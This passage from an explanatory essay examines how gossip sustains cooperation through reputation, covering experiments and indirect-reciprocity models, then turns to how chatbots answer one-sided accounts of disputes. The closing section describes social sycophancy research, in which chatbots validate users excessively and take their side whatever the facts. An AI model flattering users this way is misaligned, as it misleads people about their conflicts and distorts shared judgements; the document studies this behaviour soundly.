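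A friend who hears only Maya's side may do the same for Tom until someone else confirms the story. The friend is also less exposed than a passenger in Athens, because she can refuse Tom the spare room without confronting him. But she has to know about the pans first. If Maya has complained only to a chatbot, the friend will offer Tom the room as readily as she would anyone else.

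## Gossip and reputation

Gossip is best known for warning people like the friend with the spare room, but it can also change an offender's behaviour before anyone acts on the gossip, and it shows listeners what the people around them disapprove of. If Maya complains only to a chatbot, her complaint cannot warn anyone, though it may still have some of the other effects.

### What listeners learn and what offenders fear

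When Maya tells the friend about Tom, the friend learns how he is likely to behave as a flatmate and can turn him down. This is an example of what scholars call indirect reciprocity, in which cooperation lasts because people help those they know have treated others well. Tom loses the friend's help because of how he treated Maya, even though he has never wronged the friend. This happens only if the news reaches someone who may deal with Tom, so a complaint made only to a chatbot doesn't have this effect.

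Tom may also wash up because he expects Maya to complain to their friends if he doesn't. This deterrent depends on what Tom believes, so it can persist after she stops gossiping. If he assumes she has told everyone, he has the same reason to behave even when she has told only a chatbot. He may stop worrying once he notices that their friends still treat him as warmly as before. If he knows from the start that she takes her complaints to a chatbot, he has little to worry about.

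In *Explaining the evolution of gossip* (2024), Pan, Hsiao and colleagues used computer simulations to study why people gossip when listeners seem to get most of the benefit. In their account, people treat known gossips better to protect their own reputations, so gossips do well and become more common. If this is right, gossip partly avoids the second-order free-rider problem, because the person who talks gets something in return. Maya would lose that advantage if people knew she confided only in a chatbot.

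Gossip can also teach people the rules. Someone who hears Maya's friends groan about the pans learns that they expect flatmates to wash up, which is useful even to a listener who will never meet Tom. *How ‘who someone is’ and ‘what they did’ influences gossiping about them* distinguishes gossip that teaches rules from gossip that helps people judge a particular person. The Association for Psychological Science's *Gossip May Create Community* reports that Kim Peters and colleagues found cognitive and social benefits of gossiping about deviant behaviour in the laboratory, but that it was unclear whether ordinary conversations would have them too.

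A chatbot can do part of this teaching by telling Maya that many people would find Tom inconsiderate. But it cannot tell her what her own friends think, and her friends do not learn her view. If it also tells Tom that leaving the pans was understandable, the two flatmates may form different ideas of the rule they are supposed to share.

### Gossip compared with fines

*Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) tested whether gossip or fines increase cooperation more. The researchers recruited 265 Americans online to play four rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with new partners in every round. Each player received ten points per round, and the researchers doubled the group's contributions before sharing them out.

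Some players could send notes about their group members to the people those members would meet next. One note read, "This person only donated half their amount. Probably kind of a jerk." Other players could fine group members anonymously, paying one point for every three they took away. A third set of players could do both, and a control group could do neither.

| Average per player | With notes | Without notes | With fines | Without fines |
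|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution per round, out of 10 points | 7.4 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Total earnings over four rounds, in points | 64.3 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 65.0 |

The increase in contributions with notes narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The smaller increase with fines could easily be due to chance, although fines seemed to help somewhat in the last two rounds. The effects on earnings were much clearer. Notes raised earnings and fines lowered them.

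These averages slightly overstate the benefit of gossip alone, because each combines two groups. Players who could only send notes earned just over three points more than the control group. Among players who could fine one another, however, the option to send notes raised earnings by about 13 points. Wu and colleagues found that players with both options were less inclined to fine. Much of the financial benefit of gossip therefore seems to have come from saving people the expense of fines.

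Afterwards everyone played two rounds of a trust game, much like the one Jordan and colleagues used, without notes or fines. On average, players who had earlier been able to gossip entrusted 7.9 of their ten points to a partner and returned 40% of what they received, while the others entrusted 6.4 points and returned 32%. The earlier option to fine people made no clear difference. Cooperative habits may therefore outlast the gossip that encouraged them, at least for a few minutes. If these habits last much longer in daily life, a decline in gossip might do no visible harm at first.

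The comparison favours gossip in one respect, because players paid to impose fines but not to send notes. In *Silence Is Golden. Six Reasons Inhibiting the Spread of Third-Party Gossip*, Giardini and Wittek point out that scholars often say gossip takes little effort or risk, but have little evidence for this beyond a few old field studies. Maya, for example, could offend a friend who likes Tom, or Tom could find out what she said. Four rounds may also have been too few for fines to work. Fehr and Gächter's players had ten rounds and contributed far more when they could fine one another.

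### Gossip with the option to exclude

Players who received a bad report in that experiment still had to play with the person it described, whereas Tom's friend can refuse him the room. *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014) examined how much the option to refuse adds. The 216 participants, in sessions of 24, played three versions of a similar game. Each version lasted six rounds, and nobody met the same person twice within a version.

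The basic version had no gossip. In another version, after each round, players could send a note about one member of their group to that person's next partners. In the last version, players could also read the notes they received and then vote secretly to exclude one person from the coming round. A player who received two votes was excluded and earned nothing, and the researchers multiplied the other three players' contributions by 1.5 instead of 2. Each contributed point still returned half a point to the contributor, but the group gained less.

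| Version | Average contribution in the first round, out of 10 | Average total over six rounds, out of 60 | Change over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.9 | 17.5 | Fell |
| Gossip | 6.0 | 29.8 | Fell |
| Gossip and exclusion | 6.8 | 42.9 | Rose |

The first round is good evidence of deterrence. Nobody had written a note yet, so players must have contributed more because of what they expected to happen. But with gossip alone, contributions then fell. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that players who read about a free rider feared he would exploit them and, since they could not avoid him, protected themselves by contributing less.

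Contributions rose when groups could exclude players, even though players were excluded in 15% of rounds and the researchers counted them as contributing nothing. Players used more than four-fifths of their chances to gossip, and they wrote most about people who had contributed less than the rest of their group. The worse the notes about someone, the more likely his next group was to exclude him, and no group excluded its highest contributor.

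Excluded players contributed 2.9 points more after they returned than they had before, while other players contributed only 0.3 points more over the same period. As with disapproval points, some of that difference may arise because the excluded players had more room to improve. Exclusion lowered earnings at first by shrinking the groups, but by the fifth round individual players earned more than in either of the other versions. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* reports that Maier-Rigaud and colleagues also found that exclusion raised contributions and net earnings.

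Gossip therefore seems to have the most effect when listeners can choose whom to deal with. Maya's complaint about Tom is very useful to a friend who is about to pick a flatmate, but less useful to a colleague whose manager has already put him on a project with Tom. If Maya tells only a chatbot, the friend loses more than the colleague.

### Gossip in daily life

For *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) texted 309 Dutch adults four times a day for ten days in the spring of 2018. They asked whether participants had recently given or received information about somebody who was absent or unaware of it, and collected 5,284 reports. They never used the word "gossip", to avoid putting people off.

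About 75% of the gossip rested on first-hand experience, 74% passed between just two people, and 68% took place face to face. Because only a minority of it came second-hand, each first-hand source is important. If Maya tells only a chatbot about the pans, her friends are unlikely to hear about them unless Tom brings them up.

People often gossip after someone breaks a norm, as Molho and colleagues found, but most gossip is about something else. Only 14.8% of the Dutch reports concerned a broken social norm or rule, or two to three reports per participant over the ten days. The true number was probably higher, because each survey asked only about the latest occasion. Participants rated 36% of the gossip as negative, 33% as positive, and the rest as neutral.

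Listeners nearly always believed what they heard, rating it 6.4 on average on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They were slightly more sceptical when the speaker's interests conflicted with their own or with those of the person being discussed. Hearing the same thing from several people made no measurable difference. So Tom's friend would probably believe Maya's story without waiting for someone else to confirm it. Dores Cruz and colleagues could not check whether the gossip was true.

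The researchers looked at 335 reports in which participants had heard gossip about the trustworthiness of a person they knew. The more trustworthy the gossip made that person seem, the more participants said they would help him and the less they said they would avoid him. They also valued the relationship more, even after the researchers allowed for how much they had valued it before the ten days began, which makes it less likely that they had simply heard good things about people they already liked. Gossip was not directly linked to plans to confront anyone. On this evidence, a friend who hears about the pans may keep her distance from Tom without ever telling him why. The study measured only intentions and cannot prove that gossip caused them.

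Participants also valued their relationship with the person they gossiped with more than their relationship with the person under discussion, at 71 versus 48 on a scale from 0 to 100. When the gossip concerned a breach, they valued their relationship with the offender about 21 points less than those with the subjects of other gossip, and they thought the other person in the conversation was less close to the offender too. Choosing such listeners protects the speaker from retaliation, but it also means that many complaints go to people who have little to do with the offender. Maya is more likely to tell her sister than Tom's best friend, and her sister has nothing to withhold from him. Some of the complaints that people might take to chatbots instead would never have affected how anyone treated the offender.

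### Whether gossip is honest enough to help

Since listeners believe so much of what they hear, a lot depends on whether speakers tell the truth. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, modelled when honesty pays. A speaker has some stake in the listener and some stake in the person under discussion, meaning that the speaker gains or loses when they do. Honesty pays when

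(stake in listener × what the truth gains the listener) + (stake in target × what the truth gains the target) > 0.

Suppose the truth about Tom would save the friend 10 units of trouble and cause Tom 6, because he would have to look for another room. If Maya's stake in the friend is 0.5 and her stake in Tom is 0.2, honesty is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.8 to her, so she warns the friend. If Tom were her brother and her stake in him were 0.9, honesty would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.9 × 6 = −0.4, and she would do better to cover for him. A stake can also be negative, as between rivals, and then a speaker may gain by calling a good flatmate a bad one. The model leaves out any dislike of lying for its own sake.

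Experiments suggest that many people gossip more honestly than they need to. In one by Dietmar Fehr and Matthias Sutter, 75% of the gossip was truthful, 7% was false and the rest was unclear. Peters and Fonseca found that when participants lied, it was mostly to help the listener, for instance by exaggerating how badly someone had behaved. Participants lied twice as often when they were competing with one another.

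*Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma, 2022) reports a simulation of how different motives for gossip affect cooperation. Agents met in pairs, chose whether to cooperate, and then told their current partner about their previous one. Prosocial gossips always reported truthfully what the previous partner had done. Self-serving gossips always reported that the partner had refused to cooperate. Venting gossips reported refusals truthfully but kept quiet when the partner had cooperated. The researchers compared each population with one whose agents relied only on their own experience.

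When the computer paired agents at random, self-serving and venting gossip both reduced cooperation, because the agents came to think badly of one another. Prosocial gossip made no difference when agents were equally likely to cooperate or refuse at the start, since good and bad reports cancelled out. It increased cooperation when most agents were inclined to cooperate, but reduced it when most were not, because truthful reports were then mostly negative.

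The paper's title overstates these results, however. When agents could choose their partners, cooperation rose from 15–25% to 85–90%, and the motive for gossip hardly mattered. The agents also believed everything they heard, and they dealt with one another repeatedly, so they could often rely on experience. Someone looking for a flatmate usually has no experience with the candidates and can only ask around.

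Maya's complaints are still close to venting. She calls her sister when Tom leaves the pans unwashed, but not when he washes up. If chatbots took over only this sort of complaint, cooperation in the simulation would rise, at least among agents who could not choose their partners. But real gossip is less one-sided. The Dutch participants reported good news almost as often as bad.

Even accurate gossip may not be enough to support cooperation. In *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* (Samu, Számadó and Takács, 2020), 160 people in Budapest played prisoner's dilemma games with changing partners. After five rounds, participants could send one another happy, neutral or sad faces about other players and keep private scores of how much they trusted each one. The experiment's four versions varied in whether participants had a limited number of points to hand out and whether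 a player's average score affected their pay.

Cooperation rose immediately in three versions, but the increase was statistically significant only in the one that combined limited points with an effect on pay, where cooperation rose from 21.1% to 32.9%. In every version it later fell back to its starting level or lower. Participants mostly sent happy faces about people who had cooperated and sad ones about people who had not, so lying does not explain the decline. However, they could not choose their partners, and contributions also faded under that condition in the experiment by Feinberg and colleagues. Participants also knew one another only by number, which made reputations hard to remember.

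Listeners can check gossip by asking somebody else. Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, tested this with 234 students, who were paid partly for having better reputations than a few rivals. Students gave their rivals worse reports than they gave other players. Letting listeners ask for a second opinion on the same person reduced this bias when little money was at stake, but not when the stakes were higher. Cooperation did not increase either, averaging 30.9% with second opinions and 41.8% in the control condition, where the second message could be about somebody new.

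Second opinions often conflicted with the first, and players who could ask for them gave one another lower trust scores. Gossip can still work when reports conflict, but people may need more of it. Mari Kawakatsu and colleagues concluded from a mathematical model that the noisier gossip is, the longer people must gossip to keep cooperation stable, according to *Mechanistic model shows how much gossip is needed to foster social cooperation* (2024).

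A second opinion is probably more useful outside the laboratory, where the friend with the spare room can ask Tom's last flatmate what happened instead of receiving a sad face. But he has to be willing to tell her. If he is also used to complaining only to a chatbot, he may be out of practice at telling people such things, and the friend will hear only Maya's account.

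## How much agreement about reputations cooperation needs

Conflicting accounts can leave the friend unsure about Tom and also damage her own reputation. Suppose she believes Maya and refuses Tom the spare room. Someone who has heard only Tom's version will think she turned away a decent man for no reason, and will think worse of her. If that person then refuses her a favour, people who share her view of Tom may think worse of that person too. Mathematical models of indirect reciprocity show how such disagreements spread, and how much people must agree about one another before it is advantageous to help only those who deserve it.

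### The donation game and good standing

Most of these models use the donation game, in which one person, the donor, can give up c to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit b. Suppose c is 1 and b is 5. If everyone helps, each person gives about as often as she receives and gains a net 4 each time she does both. But in any single meeting, the donor does better by refusing. The two are unlikely to meet again, so the donor can benefit from helping only through indirect reciprocity.

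Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, showed that cooperation can evolve when players use reputations to decide whom to help. In their simulations, a player's score rose by one when he helped and fell by one when he refused, and each player helped only those whose score met his own threshold. Successful players left more offspring. In one run with 100 players, the only strategy left after 166 generations was to help anyone with a score of zero or more. With occasional mutations, cooperation came and went. Cooperative populations drifted towards helping everybody, which let free riders spread until choosier players drove them out again.

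Nowak and Sigmund also calculated that cooperation requires the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score to be greater than c/b, which is 20% in the example above. But everyone who knew a player's score in this model knew the same score, so they could never disagree about his reputation.

Later models usually reduce reputation to good or bad standing and add an assessment rule, which determines how an observer judges a donor. Three common rules differ in how they treat someone who deals with a person in bad standing.

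| What the donor did | Image Scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped someone in good standing | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused someone in good standing | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped someone in bad standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused someone in bad standing | Bad | Good | Good |

Suppose everyone knows about the pans and Tom is in bad standing. Under Image Scoring, the friend loses her good standing if she refuses him the room, which discourages her from refusing. Under Simple Standing, she keeps it whether she refuses him or takes him in. Under Stern Judging, she has to refuse him to keep it, because observers think badly of anyone who helps him. Under all three rules, Tom can recover by helping someone in good standing.

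In papers from 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched 4,096 combinations of a rule for judging people and a rule for deciding whom to help. They found eight, now called the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable even when people occasionally make mistakes. The eight include Simple Standing and Stern Judging but not Image Scoring.

### When people form their own opinions

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed public assessment, meaning that everyone always has the same opinion of each person. Under private assessment, people form their own opinions and may disagree. The two kinds of model have often produced opposite results. For example, Stern Judging tends to do best when assessment is public and very badly when it is private.

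Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, explain the difference with two quantities. The first, h, is the share of all opinions that are good. The second, h_G, is the chance that one person thinks well of someone, given that another person does. It measures opinion synchronisation, or how much members of a group agree in their opinions of the same person.

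Suppose 90% of opinions are good, so h is 0.9. If people form their opinions independently, Charlie is no more likely to think well of Bob when Alice does, so h_G is also 0.9. Alice and Charlie will still agree about Bob 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) because most opinions are good, so a group can look fairly united even when its members' opinions are unconnected. If Alice and Charlie always agree, h_G is 1. Opinions are synchronised only to the extent that h_G is higher than h.

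Murase and Hilbe proved that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when people's opinions of one another are independent. They define a norm as a rule for judging people together with a rule for deciding whom to help. A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone follows it, a newcomer who behaves differently does worse.

An example with three people shows why. Alice is deciding whether to help Bob while Charlie, who may later have the chance to help Alice, watches. Charlie will judge her by his own opinion of Bob, and Alice can't infer that opinion from her own. If she refuses Bob because she thinks badly of him, Charlie is no more likely to approve than if she had tossed a coin. Her standing with Charlie therefore depends on how often she helps, and she gains nothing by choosing whom to help.

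Alice should help everybody if an act of help brings her more on average than she gives up, and nobody if it brings her less. Helping only people she thinks well of is never the best policy, yet a population needs members who do this to keep free riders out. If help brings her exactly what she gives up, every policy does equally well, so nothing stops people who help at random from becoming more common.

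The proof also covers reputations with many grades between good and bad, but it does not show that cooperation must disappear. Earlier studies found that people who follow Simple Standing can coexist with people who help everyone, and that together they can keep out free riders. Murase and Hilbe point out that nobody knows whether this mixture would survive against a wider range of strategies.

### Stern Judging with and without agreement

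Suppose everyone judges others by Stern Judging, helps those they think well of and refuses to help the rest. Observers make a mistake in 2% of their judgements. If assessment is public, the donor and the observer always agree about the recipient. The donor helps if they both think well of the recipient and refuses if they both think badly of him. The observer approves in either case unless they make a mistake, so 98% of people are in good standing.

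If opinions are independent, the observer approves 98% of the time when he and the donor agree about the recipient, but only 2% of the time when they disagree. They agree if both think well of him, which has a chance of h × h, or if both think badly of him, which has a chance of (1 − h) × (1 − h). After everyone has formed new opinions, the share of good ones is

new h = 0.98 × [h² + (1 − h)²] + 0.02 × 2h(1 − h).

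When 98% of opinions are good, the donor and the observer agree 96.1% of the time, so the share of good opinions falls to 94.2%. They then agree less often, and the share falls to 87.6%, 77.1%, 64.1%, 53.8% and 50.3%. It settles at 50%, where they agree half the time and the formula gives 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.5. Although nobody in this population ever means to break the norm, an error rate of 2% is enough to make half of all opinions bad, because each mistaken judgement makes other people's behaviour look wrong.

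Alice then gains nothing by helping. Charlie is as likely to think badly of Bob as to think well of him. Alice's help raises her chance of Charlie's approval from 2% to 98% if he thinks well of Bob, and lowers it from 98% to 2% if he thinks badly of Bob. The average change in her chance of approval is 0.5 × 0.96 − 0.5 × 0.96 = 0. However large b is, she loses c by helping and receives no more help than a free rider does.

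Between independence and complete agreement, the benefit needed to keep free riders out depends on h_G. Under Stern Judging with the same error rate, cooperation is stable if

b/c > 1 / [(2h_G − 1) × 0.96].

h_G has to be above 0.60 if the benefit is five times the cost, and above 0.76 if it is only twice the cost. Cooperation therefore needs more agreement where it brings only modest gains, as with washing-up.

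Under Stern Judging, opinions do not line up even if everybody sees the same events. When everyone in Murase and Hilbe's model watches every act but judges it separately, h and h_G both still settle at 0.5. Two observers who disagree about Bob reach opposite conclusions about anyone who deals with him, so one mistake keeps producing new disagreements.

Simple Standing is more forgiving because both observers approve when Alice helps Bob, whatever they think of him, and they disagree only if she refuses. When everyone watches every act, h_G reaches about 0.98, and cooperation is stable if the benefit is between roughly one and two times the cost. If the benefit is larger, people do better by helping everyone, even those in bad standing. When opinions are independent, 87.5% of them still stay good under Simple Standing, but the norm is no longer evolutionarily stable.

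The fall to 50% therefore depends on a harsh rule. Few people would think badly of a friend just for renting Tom a room. Traag, Van Dooren and De Leenheer (2012), in *Dynamical Models Explaining Social Balance and Evolution of Cooperation*, note that participants in experiments tended to prefer Image Scoring, which ignores the recipient's standing. Murase and Hilbe also tried a compromise in which observers approve about half the time when someone helps a person in bad standing. With everyone watching, about 90% of opinions were good, and cooperation was stable over a wide range of benefits. Moderately lenient people can apparently tolerate much more disagreement than strict ones.

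### How gossip brings opinions together

People can also reduce disagreement by talking. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, treat gossip as copying opinions. Each person first watches one randomly chosen interaction of every other person and forms an opinion of them. People then gossip in rounds. In each round, everyone picks another person at random to consult about each group member, and adopts that person's opinion of the member. People then watch new interactions and gossip again, until the average reputations stop changing. Other people can't copy an opinion that Maya shares only with a chatbot.

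Copying opinions does not make them more accurate. If 60% of people think well of Tom, the expected share after any amount of gossip is still 60%. But some opinions happen to spread and others die out, so the group drifts towards unanimity, with a 60% chance that everyone ends up thinking well of him and a 40% chance that everyone thinks badly of him. A group that agrees on the wrong opinion still benefits, because its members can predict how others will judge them for helping or refusing Tom.

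Kawakatsu and colleagues measure the duration of gossip with τ (tau), the number of rounds divided by the number of people. Gossip multiplies disagreement by e^(−τ), where e is about 2.718. Without gossip, τ is 0 and opinions stay independent. When τ is 1, 37% of the disagreement remains. With unlimited gossip, none remains, as under public assessment.

For Stern Judging, they derived a critical duration, τ*. If people gossip for less time than this, free riders can spread through a cooperative population. In the simplified version that Murase and Hilbe give, in which donors never fail to help by accident, the formula is

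τ* = ln { [2 − r / (r − 1/(2(1 − μ)))] × [r / (r − 1/(1 − 2μ))] },

where r is b/c, μ is the error rate and ln is the natural logarithm. With r = 5 and μ = 0.02, the first bracket is 2 − 5/(5 − 0.510) = 0.886 and the second is 5/(5 − 1.042) = 1.263. Their product is 1.120, so τ* is 0.113. In a group of 100 people, this means 12 rounds of gossip each time people form new opinions. Kawakatsu and colleagues also let donors fail to help by accident 2% of the time, which raises τ* only to 0.118.

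The same formula gives these results for other benefits. The last column shows the share of good opinions at the critical duration, which is also how often people help.

| Benefit divided by cost | Critical duration τ* | Rounds needed among 100 people | Good opinions at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.316 | 32 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.113 | 12 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.055 | 6 | 53% |

When the benefit is five times the cost, gossip has to remove only about 11% of the disagreement to keep free riders out. At that level, though, people help only 56% of the time, because they still think badly of many who have done nothing wrong. They help about 72% of the time when τ is 0.4 and 94% when it is 1. A group that gossips less may therefore lose a lot of cooperation well before its gossip falls to the critical duration.

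Even with enough gossip to sustain cooperation, a group may not cooperate. Kawakatsu and colleagues simulated populations of 100 in which people copied the strategies of those who did well. Without gossip, all six populations ended up with nobody helping anyone. With gossip at τ = 0.4, some became cooperative, but those that started with too few people who helped selectively still collapsed. A group that has lost cooperation may therefore not recover it just by returning to its old level of gossip.

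Over twelve rounds of gossip, 100 people copy about 1,200 opinions about a single subject such as Tom. Much of this is wasted, because people keep asking others at random and dropping what they heard before. Kawakatsu and colleagues also studied a version in which everyone who asks consults the same person, and proved that it is mathematically equivalent. Each person would then need only a 33% chance of consulting that source, which comes to about 33 conversations about Tom instead of 1,200. One mutual friend whom everybody asks can therefore do as much for agreement as a lot of scattered gossip, and losing that friend's contribution would reduce agreement far more than losing anyone else's.

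Group size also matters because τ is the number of rounds divided by the number of people, so 1,000 people would need about 113 rounds to achieve what 100 people achieve in 12. Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions may limit the size of groups that can sustain cooperation through reputation. But the exact relationship assumes that people copy one another at random, and large groups often have newspapers, public records or well-known people whom many others consult.

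Biased gossip can help cooperation in this model. If people sometimes pass on a bad opinion as a good one, they need less gossip to sustain cooperation, because they agree sooner and think better of one another. Under Stern Judging, even a strong bias towards bad reports can help if mistakes in passing on gossip are frequent, which Kawakatsu and colleagues attribute to faster agreement. Under Simple Standing, a bias towards bad reports only makes cooperation harder to sustain. The researchers assumed that everyone has the same bias. If Maya's friends exaggerated Tom's faults while his friends played them down, each side might become more certain and the two might disagree more.

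### Agreement within groups and choice of partners

Friends on opposite sides of a quarrel often talk mainly to their own side. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) examines a population split into equal groups that gossip separately. With a benefit of twice the cost of cooperating and error rates of 2%, average reputation fell quickly as the number of groups grew. Under Stern Judging, it could fall far enough for free riders to spread. Simple Standing kept cooperation stable with any number of groups. Cooperation under Stern Judging could survive with more groups when people dealt mostly with members of their own group, because they then met fewer people who judged them by different opinions.

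Gossip can create such groups. Traag and colleagues modelled people who grow closer when they share opinions of others and drift apart when they do not. If Maya and a friend both dislike Tom, they like each other more. The population nearly always settled into at most two camps, whose members thought well of their own side and badly of the other. These people could still resist free riders, but only if the benefit of helping was about 17 times what the helper gave up, in a population of 100. More talk may therefore help Maya's friends agree with one another without bringing them any closer to agreeing with Tom's friends.

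Kawakatsu and colleagues assume that everyone has to deal with everyone else. In *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, Francesca Giardini and Daniele Vilone let simulated players choose some of their partners. The players formed groups for a public goods game, and the permanent members of each group picked the others using experience and gossip. Each round included up to five stages of gossip.

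Giardini and Vilone concluded that cooperation needs a large quantity of gossip. With only one gossip stage per round, cooperation died out in groups of every size. When half the members were permanent, cooperators needed at least five stages to win in groups of four, but only two in groups of 20. This is consistent with the finding that larger populations need more gossip, because the simulations kept the whole population at 200 and enlarged only the playing groups. Players in larger groups therefore met more people and learned more from their own experience.

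Gossip did little to support cooperation when players could not choose their partners. In groups of four with five stages of gossip, cooperation fell as the number of permanent members rose, and it disappeared once all four were permanent. This fits the experiment by Feinberg and colleagues, in which contributions rose only when players could exclude one another. Cooperation also declined faster when players gossiped only with people they thought well of, apparently because even free riders pass on useful information.

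The two models differ on which mistakes do more harm. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that it helps if people sometimes mistake bad reports for good ones. In Giardini and Vilone's simulations, such mistakes did more damage than mistaking good reports for bad ones, because they let free riders into new groups. Groups of four could misunderstand almost half of the good reports and still sustain cooperation. This is probably because gossip serves a different purpose in each model. Kawakatsu and colleagues' players need to agree on how to treat people they cannot avoid, while Giardini and Vilone's need to spot free riders before letting them in. Tom's colleagues are closer to the first situation, and the friend with the spare room is closer to the second.

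### What the models leave out

People in the donation game meet at random and have no history with one another, whereas Maya and Tom meet every evening. If he leaves his pans in the sink, she can stop cooking for him, whatever anyone else thinks. Ellickson's ranchers likewise settled many disputes between themselves, without the whole county having to agree. Murase and Hilbe acknowledge that other mechanisms, such as group structure, could sustain cooperation even when opinions are independent. Their result is most relevant to people who rarely deal with each other and so have to rely on what others think.

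Close ties also change whose opinions matter. In the model, Alice copies a randomly chosen person's opinion and gives it full weight. But Maya is more likely to believe her sister than a stranger, and she may keep helping a brother whom everyone else avoids. Agreement within her own circle also matters much more to her than agreement across the whole city. A city full of conflicting opinions could therefore contain many small groups in which reputation works well.

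Nobody in these models can explain or apologise. When Alice refuses Bob, Charlie sees only the refusal and judges it by what he already believes. In real life, Alice could tell Charlie that Bob broke three promises, which might change his mind about both of them and could stop a disagreement that would otherwise spread through the group. In the models, Tom can recover his good standing only by doing somebody a favour. He cannot admit that he was wrong, and Maya cannot accept an apology. The models may therefore exaggerate how much damage disagreement does among people who are willing to talk to those they have offended.

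The Stern Judging calculations also omit degrees of blame. People are either good or bad, and others help them fully or not at all. Tom may be a poor flatmate but an excellent colleague, and a friend could lend him a book while refusing him the room. Murase and Hilbe's theorem allows finer grades of reputation, but the critical durations above do not. Their analysis of partly synchronised opinions also covers only newcomers who act differently, not those who judge others differently. Agreement may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for a norm to be stable.

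Kawakatsu and colleagues treat the amount of gossip as fixed, but people choose whether to gossip. Someone who expects others to disagree about Tom may keep quiet, and someone who sees a quarrel spreading may talk more. Researchers also know little about how people form reputations, and *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* lists how people combine imperfect and biased information as an unsolved question. Until someone measures h and h_G in real groups, the models can show whether a loss of agreement would raise or lower cooperation, but not how close any group of friends or colleagues is to the point where cooperation would fail.

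## How chatbots answer one-sided accounts of disputes

Whether chatbots could reduce agreement within a group depends first on how many people describe their quarrels to them and on what the chatbots reply. Researchers have studied the replies in some detail. They know much less about how often people bring disputes to chatbots, because companies seldom publish such figures, and those that do count different things.

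### How often people bring disputes to chatbots

On 29 November 2026, Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported on an internal document that an employee of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had shared with the newspaper. According to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) and *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (Sky TG24, 2026), the document put life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, with nearly half of those about relationships and other interpersonal problems. These figures imply that roughly 7% of all ChatGPT conversations concern the user's dealings with other people.

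Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a much lower figure for the company's own chatbot. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from unique users. About 6% of these sought personal guidance, and 12% of that group were mainly about relationships, or about 0.7% of the 639,000.

Different definitions probably explain part of this tenfold gap. Anthropic counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, and assigned each one to its main topic, so an argument with a manager could fall under careers and one with a teenage son under parenting. People may also use the two chatbots for different things.

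Neither company counted disputes separately. The main character in Hill's article, a Manhattan hedge-fund worker, asks chatbots to polish his dating profile and interpret messages from the people he meets, which doesn't necessarily involve anyone breaking a norm. The article also mentions a couple in their forties who use ChatGPT as a mediator when their arguments get heated, so not every account of a dispute is one-sided.

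Surveys count people instead of conversations, and their figures are higher. Cheng and colleagues cite two American surveys from 2025. In one, nearly a third of teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. In the other, *Singles in America*, by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute, nearly half of adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. Judging by its title, the second survey may describe single people better than young adults in general. It would also count someone who had asked a chatbot about only one quarrel. The surveys show that using AI this way is widespread among young Americans, but not what share of their quarrels they take to a chatbot.

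### What counts as excessive agreement

A chatbot is socially sycophantic only if it affirms a user more than the facts justify. Suppose Tom tells a chatbot about the evening when Maya lost her temper. It can show empathy by replying that he must be exhausted after his long shifts, or politely suggest that Maya may have a point, without being sycophantic. If Maya was unfair, it should agree with him.

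Cheng and colleagues introduced the term because earlier tests had mostly checked whether models agreed with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France." Those tests miss cases in which a chatbot flatters a user by contradicting him. For example, Tom might type that he thinks he did something wrong, and the chatbot might answer that he did what was right for him. The chatbot has then disagreed with Tom but still told him what he hoped to hear.

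A second study with the same lead author, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face". The sociologist Erving Goffman used this word for the self-image that a person tries to maintain in front of others. A chatbot can preserve Tom's face by praising him, or by avoiding anything that would challenge him. ELEPHANT, a set of standard tests for language models, measures four ways of doing this:

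- validating the user's feelings and views
- hedging instead of giving clear guidance
- accepting the user's description of the situation without question
- taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

The researchers acknowledge that validation can comfort people and that hedging is polite in some cultures. The last habit is the clearest sign of excess because it does not depend on who behaved well.

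People can tell mild support from flattery when they see examples of each. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, collected about 1,000 questionnaires in which people read accounts of conflicts and AI replies to them. The replies had five levels: critical, neutral, "affirmative", sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic". An affirmative reply was polite and supportive within limits, while a sycophantic one took the user's side and praised them. Participants rated, for example, whether the AI would have agreed with them even if they had clearly been in the wrong. Their ratings rose with each level, especially between affirmative and sycophantic.

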